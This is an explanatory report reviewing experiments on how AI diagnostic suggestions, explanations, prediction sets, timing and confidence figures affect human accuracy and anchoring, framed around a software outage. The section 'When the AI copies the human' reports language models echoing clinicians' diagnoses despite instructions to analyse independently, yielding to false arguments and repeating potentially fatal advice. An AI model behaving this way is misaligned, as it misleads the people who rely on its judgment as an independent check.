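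AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a smaller experiment that found a clearer benefit from a different kind of explanation, heatmaps of the areas that had influenced the AI's ratings. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart: first alone, then with the AI's ratings, then with both the ratings and the heatmaps. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the ratings by one category. The heatmaps appeared to halve how often the radiologists went along with the altered ratings, from 126 of 360 readings to 63 of 360.

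However, the radiologists always saw the heatmaps in the last round, after they had already seen each mammogram twice. The researchers had also altered the ratings by hand. If the heatmaps still reflected the AI's original analysis, they may have clashed with the altered ratings and made these errors easier to notice than an AI's natural mistakes.

Results were less encouraging in the experiment on rare blood diseases, where reading the AI's reasoning did not undo the effect of a misleading answer. For each case, ChatGPT-o1 listed its ten most likely diagnoses. The 28 physicians, who worked on five cases each, scored significantly better with the list, and the improvement was mostly among those with less experience. Adding the reasoning did not significantly improve scores further.

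*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* calls a list "biased" if none of its ten entries is the correct disease. An earlier version of the model omitted the correct disease in about 30% of 158 patient records, so even a list of ten can often miss it. The odds that a physician failed to improve were 46 times as high after a biased list, and 54 times as high once the physician had also read the reasoning. These estimates are very uncertain, with a range from about 6 to several thousand. They also overstate how far the lists misled physicians, because many of those who failed to improve may have already missed the disease and simply got no help from a list that omitted it.

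An explanation probably protects people from an error only if they can check what it refers to and checking would reveal the error. A heatmap over healthy tissue meets both conditions, but a fluent argument for the wrong blood disease may cite only true findings. Every step in the explanation of B in the checkout incident is also true. A better explanation would also include what used up the connections, or state that the tool had not identified the cause.

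### Two candidates on difficult questions

A list of two is short enough to read properly, and it is most valuable when the AI is unsure. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested such a list in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, using questions on which GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, was least confident. The questions included logic puzzles, long texts, science problems and conversations in which an AI assistant might be acting deceptively. The participants were online workers rather than experts. Some answered alone, while others saw the model's two most likely answers with a brief explanation of each.

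On the 122 questions in the main analysis, showing participants the two candidates raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, which is about what the model scored alone. Most of the benefit came on questions the model got right, where participants' accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. On questions the model got wrong, it rose only from 19.3% to 24.6%, which could be due to chance. Participants still adopted an AI suggestion 61% of the time on these questions. Of the answers they adopted, 22% were correct, presumably because the second candidate was sometimes right. When they rejected the suggestions, they were right 28.9% of the time.

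The 61% is clear evidence of over-reliance, but the candidates did no harm on average, since accuracy did not fall even where the model was wrong. Xu and colleagues did not test showing only one suggestion, so we cannot tell from their experiment whether adding a second candidate reduces anchoring on the first.

Xu and colleagues looked for signs of this anchoring. On several logic and science questions, most participants passed over a correct suggestion, often the second of the two. The researchers suspect that people anchored on the first, but they base this on only seven questions, and participants may have reasonably assumed that the model had put its better answer first.

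Leaving the right answer out of the candidates also affected accuracy. On 15 questions, most people without suggestions were right, but most of those who saw two wrong candidates were not. These were often tedious tasks, such as working through nested logical expressions, where a suggestion offered a shortcut. On another 18 questions, most people answered correctly despite seeing two wrong candidates, often because one was a near miss they could easily correct. An outage tool that names the right service but the wrong fault could help in the same way.

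Shuffling the list would remove the effect of order, but it would also waste time whenever the most likely cause ended up at the bottom. A tool could instead keep the ranking and open its message with the check that would tell the causes apart. The checkout engineer would then read "undo the release on one machine" before she read that the database was the most likely cause. None of these experiments tested that arrangement.

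### Lists that grow with the AI's uncertainty

A list of fixed length looks the same whether the AI is nearly certain or almost guessing. A prediction set is a list of variable length, built to contain the true answer in a stated share of cases, such as 90%. The usual way to build one, conformal prediction, uses past cases to set how likely an answer must be to be included.

Suppose the checkout team has 99 past incidents with confirmed causes. For each one, it looks up the probability the tool gave the true cause. The team then chooses the highest cut-off that the true cause met in at least (n + 1)(1 − α) incidents, rounded up, where n is the number of past incidents and α is the allowed error rate. For a 90% set, that is 100 × 0.9, or 90 of the 99. If the cut-off is 20%, the tool lists every cause it gives at least 20%. At 02:10 it would list B and A but leave out C. In an incident where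 it gave one cause 95%, it would list only that cause.

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested prediction sets on 450 online participants. They named an object in a photograph, identified the emotion in an online comment, or classified a name in a sentence. They worked without help, with a fixed list of three suggestions, or with a prediction set. The sets contained the right answer about as often as the fixed lists but were shorter, averaging 1.7 to 2.5 entries.

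Participants with prediction sets were significantly more accurate than those with fixed lists in all three tasks. In the emotion task, they were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those with fixed lists. The sets helped most when they contained a single answer, so much of the advantage seems to have come from showing fewer hypotheses when the AI was sure. When Cresswell and colleagues made the sets for the emotion task longer, accuracy fell to 56.9%. The model alone scored 67.2% in that task, so participants would have done better by always taking its first answer.

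Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, also tested a single suggestion. They asked 600 people to label 16 pictures each, choosing from 1,000 possible labels. Accuracy was 41% without AI, 63% with one suggestion, 64% with ten and 66% with a prediction set, so the length of the list made little difference on average. It mattered more on difficult pictures:

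| Type of difficult picture | No AI | One suggestion | Ten suggestions | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undistorted, with a shorter set | not reported here | 56% | 65% | 74% |
| Distorted, with a set averaging 30 labels | 24% | 17% | 36% | 45% |
| Distorted, with a set averaging 91 labels | 52% | 41% | 30% | 51% |

The distortions, such as blur and artificial snow, imitated conditions absent from the model's training data. In the last row, the ten suggestions contained the right label only 20% of the time, and people who saw them did much worse than people with no AI. The prediction sets grew long enough to keep the right label, but a list of 91 labels didn't help anyone. An outage tool in this situation would do better to post only the data it has gathered.

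People often missed the right answer even when it was on their list. When people with ten suggestions mislabelled an undistorted picture, the correct label was on their list 80% of the time. Lists also seemed to discourage people from looking elsewhere. About 60% of participants with a single suggestion described searching the full set of labels for a better match, compared with fewer than 30% in each group that saw a list. This may be because a single wrong label is easy to recognise as wrong, while ten plausible ones can seem to cover every possibility. That fits Spitzer and colleagues' explanation of the radiologists' behaviour.

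The stated rate is also easy to misread. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, point out that it is an average over many cases and may not apply to the case at hand. For example, if five incidents in six are familiar, and the sets contain the true cause 98% of the time for familiar incidents but only half the time for unfamiliar ones, the overall rate is 90%. The guarantee also assumes that new cases resemble the past ones used to set the cut-off, and a major change to the system could break that assumption. A plain set also does not show which member is more likely, so the engineer who sees A and B still needs a way to choose between them.

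### Evidence without a recommendation

Evaluative AI avoids putting any cause first. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version that scores each piece of evidence by its weight, which is the logarithm of this ratio:

probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true / probability of the observation if it is false

A ratio above 1 supports the hypothesis, and a ratio below 1 counts against it. In the checkout example, the exhausted connections have a probability of 0.95 if B is true and 0.675 if it is false, so the ratio is 1.4 and the support for B is weak. If undoing the release stops one machine's errors, the ratio for A is 10. An engineer who saw both ratios would know to focus on the result of undoing the release.

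Le and colleagues asked 302 people without special expertise to judge whether 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. They chose the houses so that the AI's predictions were wrong for half of them. One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence for it. A second saw the same evidence without the prediction, and a third saw the evidence for and against all three price ranges.

| Measure | Prediction with evidence | Evidence for the hidden prediction | Evidence for every price range |
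|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Disagreed with the AI when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Average time | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

People who saw evidence for every price range made the best judgements as measured by the Brier score, which penalises people for being confident and wrong, and they took no longer than the others. Showing the evidence for a prediction but hiding the prediction itself worked badly because people found it hard to interpret evidence for an unnamed answer and often ignored it.

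The advantage depends on how often the AI is wrong. Showing evidence for every option instead of a recommendation cut agreement with wrong predictions by 20.6 percentage points but raised disagreement with right ones by 6.6. If people reacted the same way to a more accurate AI, the two effects would cancel out at about 76% accuracy, and above that the recommendation would produce fewer errors. The threshold would be lower if some of those who avoided the AI's wrong answer chose another wrong one. A tool that is right 87% of the time on live incidents might therefore help more by naming a cause, while one that is right 45% of the time should probably show only evidence.

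Evidence can mislead people even without a recommendation. In a follow-up experiment with 95 people, all the evidence shown for one house favoured a medium price, and some of it counted strongly against a high one. Every participant who saw this display chose medium, but the true price was high. An outage tool with no access to the release log could mislead responders in the same way.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, looked for effects of AI support that measuring accuracy alone would miss. They gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. An AI that was right 70% of the time gave four of the five groups either a recommendation or tools for exploring the evidence. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw recommendations needed less evidence before they accepted a theme.

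Two people can be equally good at telling real themes from false ones but differ in how much evidence they need before accepting one. Someone who accepts 60% of real themes and 10% of false ones distinguishes them about as well as someone who accepts 70% and 15%, but the second person has a lower threshold. Benk and Miller measured this threshold on a scale where zero is neutral and higher numbers mean more caution. It was about 1.16 without AI. A recommendation lowered it by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. When people could explore alternatives alongside a recommendation, the threshold still fell by 0.21. Only the group that explored the evidence without a recommendation stayed close to the unaided level, but they took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for people who saw only a recommendation.

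The change, which Benk and Miller call a hidden bias, may not have been harmful. Unaided participants were very reluctant to accept a theme, so the recommendations moved them towards a neutral threshold. In an outage, a lower threshold matters mainly when the engineer cannot easily reverse her action.

Both experiments fixed the possible answers in advance (three price ranges, or a theme that was either present or absent), but the possible causes of an outage aren't fixed. If the engineer chooses which hypotheses to examine, she may never ask about the release. An evaluative tool for outages would therefore have to propose some causes and let her add others. Like any list, its proposals could anchor her through their order and what they leave out. Yin and colleagues suggest having several AI models with different sources and reasoning styles debate the hypotheses. This might turn up a cause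 that one model would miss, but it is only a research proposal so far.

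## Choosing when to show the AI's diagnosis

The checkout team has decided to show the on-call engineer a ranked list of causes and now has to choose when to show it. The tool may finish its analysis before she opens her laptop. If the list arrives with the alert, she will read that the database is the most likely cause before she looks at any graphs. If the team makes her wait and the tool is right, customers will go longer without being able to pay. Results from medical trials conflict on which order works better, partly because the trials tested different kinds of advice.

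### Five ways to time a diagnosis

| Timing | What the checkout engineer would see |
|---|---|
| At once | An alert at 02:10 that already lists the AI's causes |
| On request | An alert with the data and a button that reveals the causes |
| After a fixed delay | The data at 02:10 and the causes a few minutes later |
| After a provisional view | The data at 02:10 and the causes once she has written down her own |
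| Continuously | Causes from the start, in an order that changes as new evidence arrives |

A workflow is AI-first if the responder sees the AI's diagnosis before recording her own view, and human-first if she sees it only afterwards. Delayed disclosure means withholding the diagnosis until a set time or until she has recorded a provisional view.

A button lets the engineer choose when to see the AI's diagnosis, but people often don't know when they need help. *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* (Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues, 2014) cites a trial in which junior doctors treating children could consult a diagnosis program called Isabel. The doctors sought and examined its advice only about 2% of the time. An engineer who feels sure of B has little reason to press the button, even though she may be the one who most needs the AI's diagnosis.

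A fixed delay before showing the AI's diagnosis should start when the engineer opens the incident. If the delay is five minutes from the alert, and she takes five minutes to wake up and log in, she will see the AI's suggested causes before she has done any thinking of her own. A tool as slow as Anthropic's needs no added delay, although the engineers using it may not write down the view they form while they wait.

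### Making people think first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested four of these timings, all except continuous display, on 199 online workers. Each worker looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a lower-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and its top four replacements, with an explanation for each. Some of its suggestions were deliberately wrong.

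One group had no AI. Two groups saw the suggestions immediately, and one of these also saw a confidence figure when the AI's confidence was low. The other three groups each faced a different obstacle. One had to click a button to see the suggestions, another had to wait 30 seconds while the screen showed a message that the AI was processing the image, and the third had to give their own answer first and then decide whether to change it. Buçinca and colleagues call these obstacles cognitive forcing functions, a term from medicine for anything that interrupts a quick judgement at the moment of decision, such as a checklist or a diagnostic time-out.

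The obstacles significantly reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestions and explanations at once, but people still followed some wrong suggestions on meals they would have handled better alone. Users gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The obstacles mainly helped people who already enjoy mental effort, so a forced pause might help a team's most careful engineers and do little for the rest.

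This experiment is old, and its participants had no training in the task and nothing at stake. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) summarises two others from the same period that found smaller effects. In one, lay participants were only slightly more accurate when asked for a prediction before seeing the AI's. In the other, the order made no detectable difference.

### Radiologists who answered first

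Fogliato and colleagues tested whether experts would behave differently. They showed 40 X-rays of dogs to each of 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. For each X-ray, the radiologists decided which of 33 possible findings were present. The AI gave a confidence figure for each finding and put a red triangle beside any it rated at 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output with the X-ray. The other eight recorded their answers first, then clicked a button to see the output and could revise their answers.

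| Measure | AI's output shown at once | AI's output shown after a provisional answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Median time per X-ray | 152 seconds | 139 seconds |
| X-rays on which they found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

The accuracy figures cover only findings on which radiologists usually agree, where the right answer is most certain. Radiologists who answered first agreed less with the AI when it was wrong, but also when it was right. Overall, the AI was 94% accurate, compared with 91% for radiologists who saw its output at once and 90% for those who answered first, so agreeing less with the AI did not improve their accuracy.

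A finding that the AI rates at 61% is hardly more likely to be real than one it rates at 59%, but only the first gets a red triangle. Radiologists who saw the triangles at once reported 20% of the findings rated just below the cut-off and 48% of those just above it, a jump of 28 points. Radiologists who answered first reported 25% and 40%, a jump of 15 points. They rarely changed an answer after seeing a triangle, so most of their 15 points must reflect real differences between the X-rays. The 13-point difference between the two jumps is a rough estimate of how much the triangle itself influenced the radiologists who saw it at once. This influence is anchoring in the strict sense because the triangle added almost nothing to the evidence.

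The effect was much weaker where mistakes mattered most. For findings that needed immediate care, the radiologists accepted 67% of the AI's flags when they saw them right away and 65% when they had given their own answer first. For less serious findings, the figures were 76% and 65%.

The eight radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's output seem to have anchored on their own first answers instead. They revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers, about 5% of those the AI disagreed with, even though the AI was more accurate than they were. Those who saw its output at once appear to have taken disagreement more seriously. When they reported a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, they said they would ask a colleague for a second opinion 22% of the time, compared with 9% for those who had answered first.

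Lay people revised their diagnoses far more readily in another experiment. Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Difference?*, asked 81 members of the public to diagnose short cases from three options, then played them a spoken AI recommendation. Participants changed their diagnosis 45.7% of the time when the AI contradicted them. Lay people have more reason than radiologists to defer, but these participants also had to choose a diagnosis again after hearing the AI, whereas a radiologist could leave 33 answers as they were and move on. A human-first tool for outages could likewise ask the engineer to explicitly keep or change her view.

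Giving provisional answers did not slow the radiologists overall, but with only 8 and 11 people in the two groups, the experiment could have missed a sizeable difference. The radiologists who answered first still felt that the AI slowed them down. They rated it 2.5 on a seven-point scale for making them faster, compared with 4.2 from the other group. A researcher quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* expects professionals in fields such as healthcare to tolerate more friction than ordinary consumers, but these ratings suggest that their tolerance is limited too.

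### Lists for doctors, early and late

Kostopoulou and colleagues worry instead that doctors form their first hypotheses within seconds of meeting a patient, so advice that arrives at the end may come too late to change what they look for. By this argument, a doctor should see the tool's suggestions before she forms her own theory.

To test this, they recruited 297 British general practitioners (GPs), who diagnosed nine simulated patients online while talking to a researcher by phone. The patients had chest pain, abdominal pain or breathlessness, and in each case a more common disease could explain some of the symptoms. One group had no help. A second group saw a list of possible diagnoses before asking any questions. The list had 17 entries on average, in random order, and stayed on the screen for at least 20 seconds. The third group submitted a diagnosis, then saw a list of the diseases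 that their questions had not ruled out, and could ask more questions or change their answer.

GPs diagnosed correctly 63% of the time without help, 69% with the early list and 65% with the late list. The early list raised the odds of a correct diagnosis by a factor of 1.31, which was statistically significant. The late list raised them by a factor of 1.10, which could easily be due to chance. Kostopoulou and colleagues conclude that support should come early, but the difference between the early and late lists could also be due to chance. Their explanation also needs more evidence, since they found no difference between the groups in how much information the GPs requested or how long they took.

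The trial shows that an early list can help, but not that an early diagnosis is harmless. The list always included the correct disease, and its order was random, so no entry looked like a favourite. An engineer who reads "the database, 60%" at 02:10 faces a much stronger anchor than a GP who reads 17 diseases in no particular order.

Sibbald, Monteiro and colleagues (2021), in *Should electronic differential diagnosis support be used early or late*, found no advantage in showing lists of possible diagnoses early. Their volunteers were 67 medical students, 62 residents and 61 practising doctors at six Canadian medical schools. Some saw a list from Isabel after reading only the patient's main complaint, and others after reading the full case. The trial's entry in the ISRCTN public register, *Reducing errors made by clinicians when making a diagnosis*, records that the researchers expected the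 early list to help more. According to a summary by Patient Safety Learning (2021), the lists increased the number of hypotheses and the chance of a correct diagnosis whether they were shown early or late.

### Seventy clinicians and a chatbot

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared showing physicians an AI's analysis before and after they gave their own. The AI was a version of GPT-4 with special instructions for working with a clinician. The 70 participants were US physicians, almost all internal medicine specialists, and each had an hour to work through up to six written cases. In the AI-first group, 27 physicians pasted the case into the chatbot and saw its analysis before answering. In the AI-second group, 43 physicians wrote their answers using conventional resources such as Google and medical references, then pasted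 the case and their answers into the chatbot.

The chatbot was supposed to list five diagnoses and seven next steps, then produce a table that compared its ideas with the physician's and included a critique of each diagnosis. Other physicians graded the final answers out of 19 without knowing which group each came from. They gave points for plausible diagnoses, evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and sensible next steps.

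The AI-first group scored 85% on average. The AI-second group averaged 75% on its first answers, which physicians gave using only conventional resources, and 82% after using the AI. Some of that improvement could have come from looking at each case a second time, and physicians who knew that help was coming may have tried less hard at first.

The 3-point difference between the two orders was not statistically significant. Everett and colleagues designed the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, and their results are consistent with anything from a 2-point advantage for AI-second to an 8-point advantage for AI-first. The AI-first group scored significantly higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, by 8.9 points. These parts of the score would affect a patient most, but this was one of several secondary comparisons, so the result needs to be replicated.

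Anchoring was also unlikely to do much harm in the trial, because nobody planted wrong advice. The AI averaged 87% by itself, so a physician who moved towards its answer usually improved. Even so, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps fell after 8% of the AI-second group's consultations with the chatbot, and rose after 36%. The same calculation is impossible for the AI-first group, because its members recorded no answers before consulting the chatbot.

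AI-first physicians took 631 seconds per case on average and AI-second physicians took 688, a difference that could be due to chance. Six of the 43 AI-second physicians did not follow the procedure on every case. Some, for example, pasted in the case without their own answers. When Everett and colleagues excluded these six, the gap grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant. If one physician in seven skips steps in a supervised trial, a tired engineer at 2 a.m. will probably skip them too, or type a token guess such as "db?" to unlock the AI's list. Unlike the radiologists, nearly all the physicians in both groups said they enjoyed working with the tool.

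Differences in how often the AI was wrong may explain much of the disagreement between these trials. Among the radiologists, seeing the AI's output at once raised accuracy by 2 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4 when the AI was wrong. If those figures held in general, AI-first would produce better answers whenever the AI was right more than two-thirds of the time. That threshold is only a rough guide, because the uncertainty in each figure is about as large as the figure itself. But it fits the slight advantage for AI-first in Everett and colleagues' trial, where the AI was good, and Buçinca and colleagues' finding that people need protection when an AI is deliberately made to give wrong answers.

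### Suggestions during a live consultation

Written cases make it easy to separate "before" from "after", but in a real investigation a tool can revise its list of diagnoses after every new piece of evidence. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested this continuous display. Thirteen Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, whose cases the researchers had chosen for difficulty. In 140 of these, an AI listened to the conversation and displayed a changing list of diagnoses, along with questions to ask and examinations to consider.

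Each physician could submit up to three diagnoses. After statistical adjustment, these included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with the AI and 62.3% without it. Accuracy of the first diagnosis alone rose from 47.8% to 57.0%, but this increase was not statistically significant. Consultations with the AI took 10.7% longer, an extra 35 seconds on average.

The researchers also ran the AI when physicians could not see it, to measure how often physicians would have made its mistakes anyway. When the AI's leading suggestion was wrong, physicians gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they could see the AI and 38.8% of the time if they could not. Only the difference of 17 percentage points could be over-reliance, and it was not statistically significant. Anyone who looked only at the 55.8% figure would have blamed the AI for many mistakes that physicians would have made without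 it.

The AI appeared to help most in the hardest cases and to do slight harm in the easiest. However, the researchers classed a case as hard if unaided physicians had done badly on it, so chance variation in those physicians' performance exaggerates the contrast. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the tool. The study compared the continuous display only with no AI, so it does not show whether showing the diagnosis at a different time would have worked better.

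Continuous display also lets the physician and the AI influence each other. The AI's only input was the conversation, and the physician decided what to ask. If she never asked about a symptom, the AI could not take it into account, and its list would reflect her line of thought. An outage tool that updates its list of causes from the dashboards an engineer opens would have the same weakness. If she opens only database dashboards, the tool will have data only about the database.

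### When the AI copies the human

An AI cannot give an independent second opinion if it has already read the human's diagnosis, yet the usual argument for human-first workflows depends on that independence. In the AI-second group, the chatbot received the physician's answers in the same message as the case. It was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but it often did not.

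Everett and colleagues checked 58 cases, 29 from each group. In 48% of the AI-second cases, all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list. When the AI had not seen any physician's answers, its list contained all three of a physician's diagnoses for the same case only 3% of the time. Next steps overlapped completely in 52% of the AI-second cases and 24% of the others. The sample came from only two of the six written cases, and the researchers checked only after noticing the pattern, but the difference in diagnoses is too large to dismiss as chance.

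Lopez, Everett and colleagues studied the problem on a larger scale in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026). They gave 61 published hospital cases to eight AI models. Some models were tested with different amounts of reasoning, which made 21 versions in all. Each version diagnosed a case alone, then again with notes from a simulated clinician and an instruction to do its own analysis. Expert notes included the correct diagnosis, while misleading notes left it out.

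Expert notes made the models 20.4 percentage points more likely to include the correct diagnosis, although the models could have done this just by copying the notes. Misleading notes made them 5.4 points less likely to include it on average, but the effect varied widely between models. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro was almost unaffected. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points with no extra reasoning, but only 1.7 to 4.4 points with more. Everett and colleagues used a model from GPT-4o's generation, so their figure of 48% may overstate how much newer models copy.

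The models also repeated dangerous advice from the misleading notes, which included some next steps that expert reviewers judged could lead to a patient's death. Over 20 runs of each case, the average model version repeated 32% of these steps at least once. Keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs cut this to 5%, but it also removed about a fifth of the helpful steps from the expert notes.

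An AI can also change its independent diagnosis when someone disagrees with it. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 308 exam-style questions. When GPT-4o had answered correctly and a clinician told it that it was wrong, it switched to the clinician's wrong answer 1.2% of the time. This rose to 31.2% when the clinician added a plausible but false argument. Sound arguments corrected 93.5% of its initial errors.

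Zhu and colleagues found that models were also influenced by the status of the person who disagreed and by how many people did. Claude Sonnet 5, a much newer model, adopted a differing answer from a medical student 3.5% of the time and the same answer from a specialist 14.4% of the time. When one physician gave a wrong answer without reasons, GPT-4o abandoned a correct answer in 1.4% of cases. When three physicians agreed with each other, it did so in 22.0%. An incident channel in which a senior engineer has written "it's the database" and two colleagues have agreed would influence a tool that reads the channel in a similar way.

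Making models more resistant to persuasion is only a partial solution, because they may also reject valid corrections. In Lopez and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 kept a correct diagnosis against a persuasive wrong argument 54.3% of the time without extra reasoning and 93.8% with the most reasoning, but its rate of accepting valid corrections fell from 86.4% to 26.3%.

Copying matters because it makes agreement less informative. Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 60% chance that B is the root cause. Working alone, the tool would name B 80% of the time if B is the root cause and 15% of the time if it is not. If the tool names B independently, her confidence should rise to:

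(0.60 × 0.80) / (0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.15) = 89%

Now suppose the tool reads her view first and simply repeats it half the time. It will name B 90% of the time if B is the root cause, and 57.5% of the time if it is not. Her confidence should then rise only to:

(0.60 × 0.90) / (0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.575) = 70%

Copying also halves the number of useful warnings. When B is wrong, the independent tool contradicts her 85% of the time and the copying tool only 42.5%.

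The engineer probably won't make this correction herself. In an experiment by Röthlingshöfer and colleagues, people became more confident when the AI agreed with them, although the researchers had scripted it to agree in half of the trials regardless of the person's diagnosis. An engineer who writes "database" and reads "database" from the AI a minute later may feel that two investigators reached the same conclusion, even though there was only one investigation.

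The engineer and the AI should therefore each analyse the incident before either sees the other's conclusion. The instructions in both medical studies failed to keep the AI independent, so the software has to enforce the separation. It can start the AI's analysis when the alert fires, keep the incident channel and the engineer's notes out of the AI's inputs, and save the result before anybody discusses it. If a later conversation changes the AI's diagnosis, the team can still see the original. Even with this separation, the engineer and the AI can miss the same thing, for example when neither has the release log.

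The engineer may know something that the AI needs, such as that a colleague restarted the database at 02:05. She can give it that observation without adding her theory. When she wants the AI to consider her theory, she should say how unsure she is. Lopez and colleagues added a sentence to the clinician's notes saying that the clinician was not confident in their reasoning. With GPT-5, this recovered the accuracy lost to misleading notes without reducing the benefit of good ones.

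### A timing rule for the checkout incident

None of these trials tested engineers during an outage, so a rule for the checkout team has to rest partly on arithmetic. The team can first separate what the engineer needs to stop the harm from what she needs to find the cause. At 02:10 the tool should immediately show which services are failing, what has changed recently, and which of those changes she can safely reverse. The list of changes should include the 02:00 release whether or not anyone suspects it. Seeing it there may influence her, but she can test whether it caused the outage within minutes by undoing it. The tool can show its ranked causes after she has recorded a provisional view, unless the wait would do serious damage.

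If harm builds up at a steady rate, that rate doesn't change how long a wait is worthwhile. When 100 orders fail every minute, each minute does the same harm, so the earlier comparison in minutes still applies. For a tool that is right 80% of the time, a safeguard that halves detours is worth a wait of up to 4.5 minutes. The limit is the same at 1,000 failed orders a minute, because the wait and a long detour both do ten times as much harm.

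The answer changes if the harm accelerates or becomes irreversible. For example, the shop might hold unpaid orders in a queue that will overflow and lose them permanently. In the earlier illustration, the repair took 15 minutes after a right diagnosis and 105 minutes after a wrong one. If a four-minute wait halved the detour, these times would become 19 and 86.5 minutes. For simplicity, suppose every incident takes exactly these times.

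| Time until the queue overflows | Incidents fixed in time with the causes shown at once | Incidents fixed in time with a four-minute wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0% | 0% |
| 17 minutes | 80% | 0% |
| 60 minutes | 80% | 80% |
| 90 minutes | 80% | 100% |

With 10 minutes left, neither design helps, and only a mitigation that doesn't require a diagnosis can save the orders. With 17 minutes left, the wait uses up time needed even when the diagnosis is right. With 90 minutes left, there is enough time after the wait to recover from a wrong diagnosis. The table probably understates the benefit of waiting, since the engineer can investigate during those four minutes and may find the cause herself. It may also overstate the benefit, because nobody has shown that writing down a provisional view halves detours in real outages.

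| State of the checkout at 02:10 | What the engineer does first | When she sees the AI's causes |
|---|---|---|
| A few orders are failing each minute, at a steady rate | Undoes the release on one machine | After she records a view, or after four minutes if she has none |
| Most orders are failing, at a steady rate | Undoes the release everywhere | On the same terms, while the change takes effect |
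| Failures are spreading quickly, or permanent losses are minutes away | Undoes the release and limits traffic | At once |

The responder's provisional view can be a single line, such as "out of connections, don't know why, checking traffic next". She can write it in a few seconds while she waits to see whether the rollback reduces the errors. The four-minute limit means that someone who has no idea what is wrong still gets help. The clock starts when she opens the incident, and she should be able to override the limit, because she may learn that permanent losses are close before the tool detects it.

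If the team cannot safely reverse the release, it has no quick mitigation and depends more on the diagnosis. If the incident is growing fast, that is a reason to show the AI's suggested causes immediately and accept some anchoring. If it is growing more slowly, the engineer has more reason to record her own view before seeing them, because a wrong repair would be harder to undo.

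## Stating how confident the AI is

The tool shows the checkout engineer a probability with each cause: 60% for the database (B), 25% for the release (A) and 15% for the payment provider (C). These figures could protect her from anchoring, since a 40% chance that B is wrong is a good reason to keep looking. They could also mislead her if they don't match how often the tool is right.

### Checking a confidence figure

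A tool is calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of its diagnoses that prove correct. For example, 80% of the diagnoses it gives with 80% confidence should be right. The checkout team can test this on resolved incidents. Suppose the tool gave its first diagnosis with 80% confidence in each of 100 past incidents, and postmortems confirmed 60 of those diagnoses. The tool was overconfident by 20 percentage points. This is very unlikely to be bad luck, because a tool that was right 80% of the time would almost never get as few as 60 out of 100 right. With only ten incidents, though, a tool that was right 80% of the time would get six or fewer right about one time in eight, so a small team needs to collect cases for a while before it can judge.

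The Brier score puts a number on the error. For each incident, the team takes the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the diagnosis was right, 0 if it was wrong), squares it, and averages the results. A right diagnosis at 80% contributes 0.04, and a wrong one contributes 0.64:

0.60 × 0.04 + 0.40 × 0.64 = 0.28

If the tool had stated 60% every time, its score would have been:

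0.60 × 0.16 + 0.40 × 0.36 = 0.24

A lower score is better, and no other fixed confidence figure would have scored below 0.24 on these incidents. A tool could still improve its score by diagnosing only the easiest incidents, so *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) recommends reporting both the score and how often the model declines to answer.

### Why calibration is not enough

A tool that always states 60% is perfectly calibrated on these incidents, but that figure doesn't help the engineer tell a right diagnosis from a wrong one. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) makes the same point about any constant forecast that equals the overall accuracy. To be useful, the figure must be higher for right diagnoses than for wrong ones.

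| Confidence the tool states | Diagnoses that were right | Calibrated | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% in all 100 incidents | 60 of 100 | No | 0.28 |
| 60% in all 100 incidents | 60 of 100 | Yes | 0.24 |
| 90% in 40 incidents, 40% in the other 60 | 36 of 40 and 24 of 60 | Yes | 0.18 |

Every row has the same number of right diagnoses, but only the tool in the last row gives the team a reason to show some diagnoses and hold back others. In the earlier illustration, an incident took 60 minutes unaided, 15 with a right diagnosis and 105 with a wrong one. With those times, the average incident would take 51 minutes if the team showed all 100 diagnoses and 45.6 minutes if it showed only the 40 strong ones.

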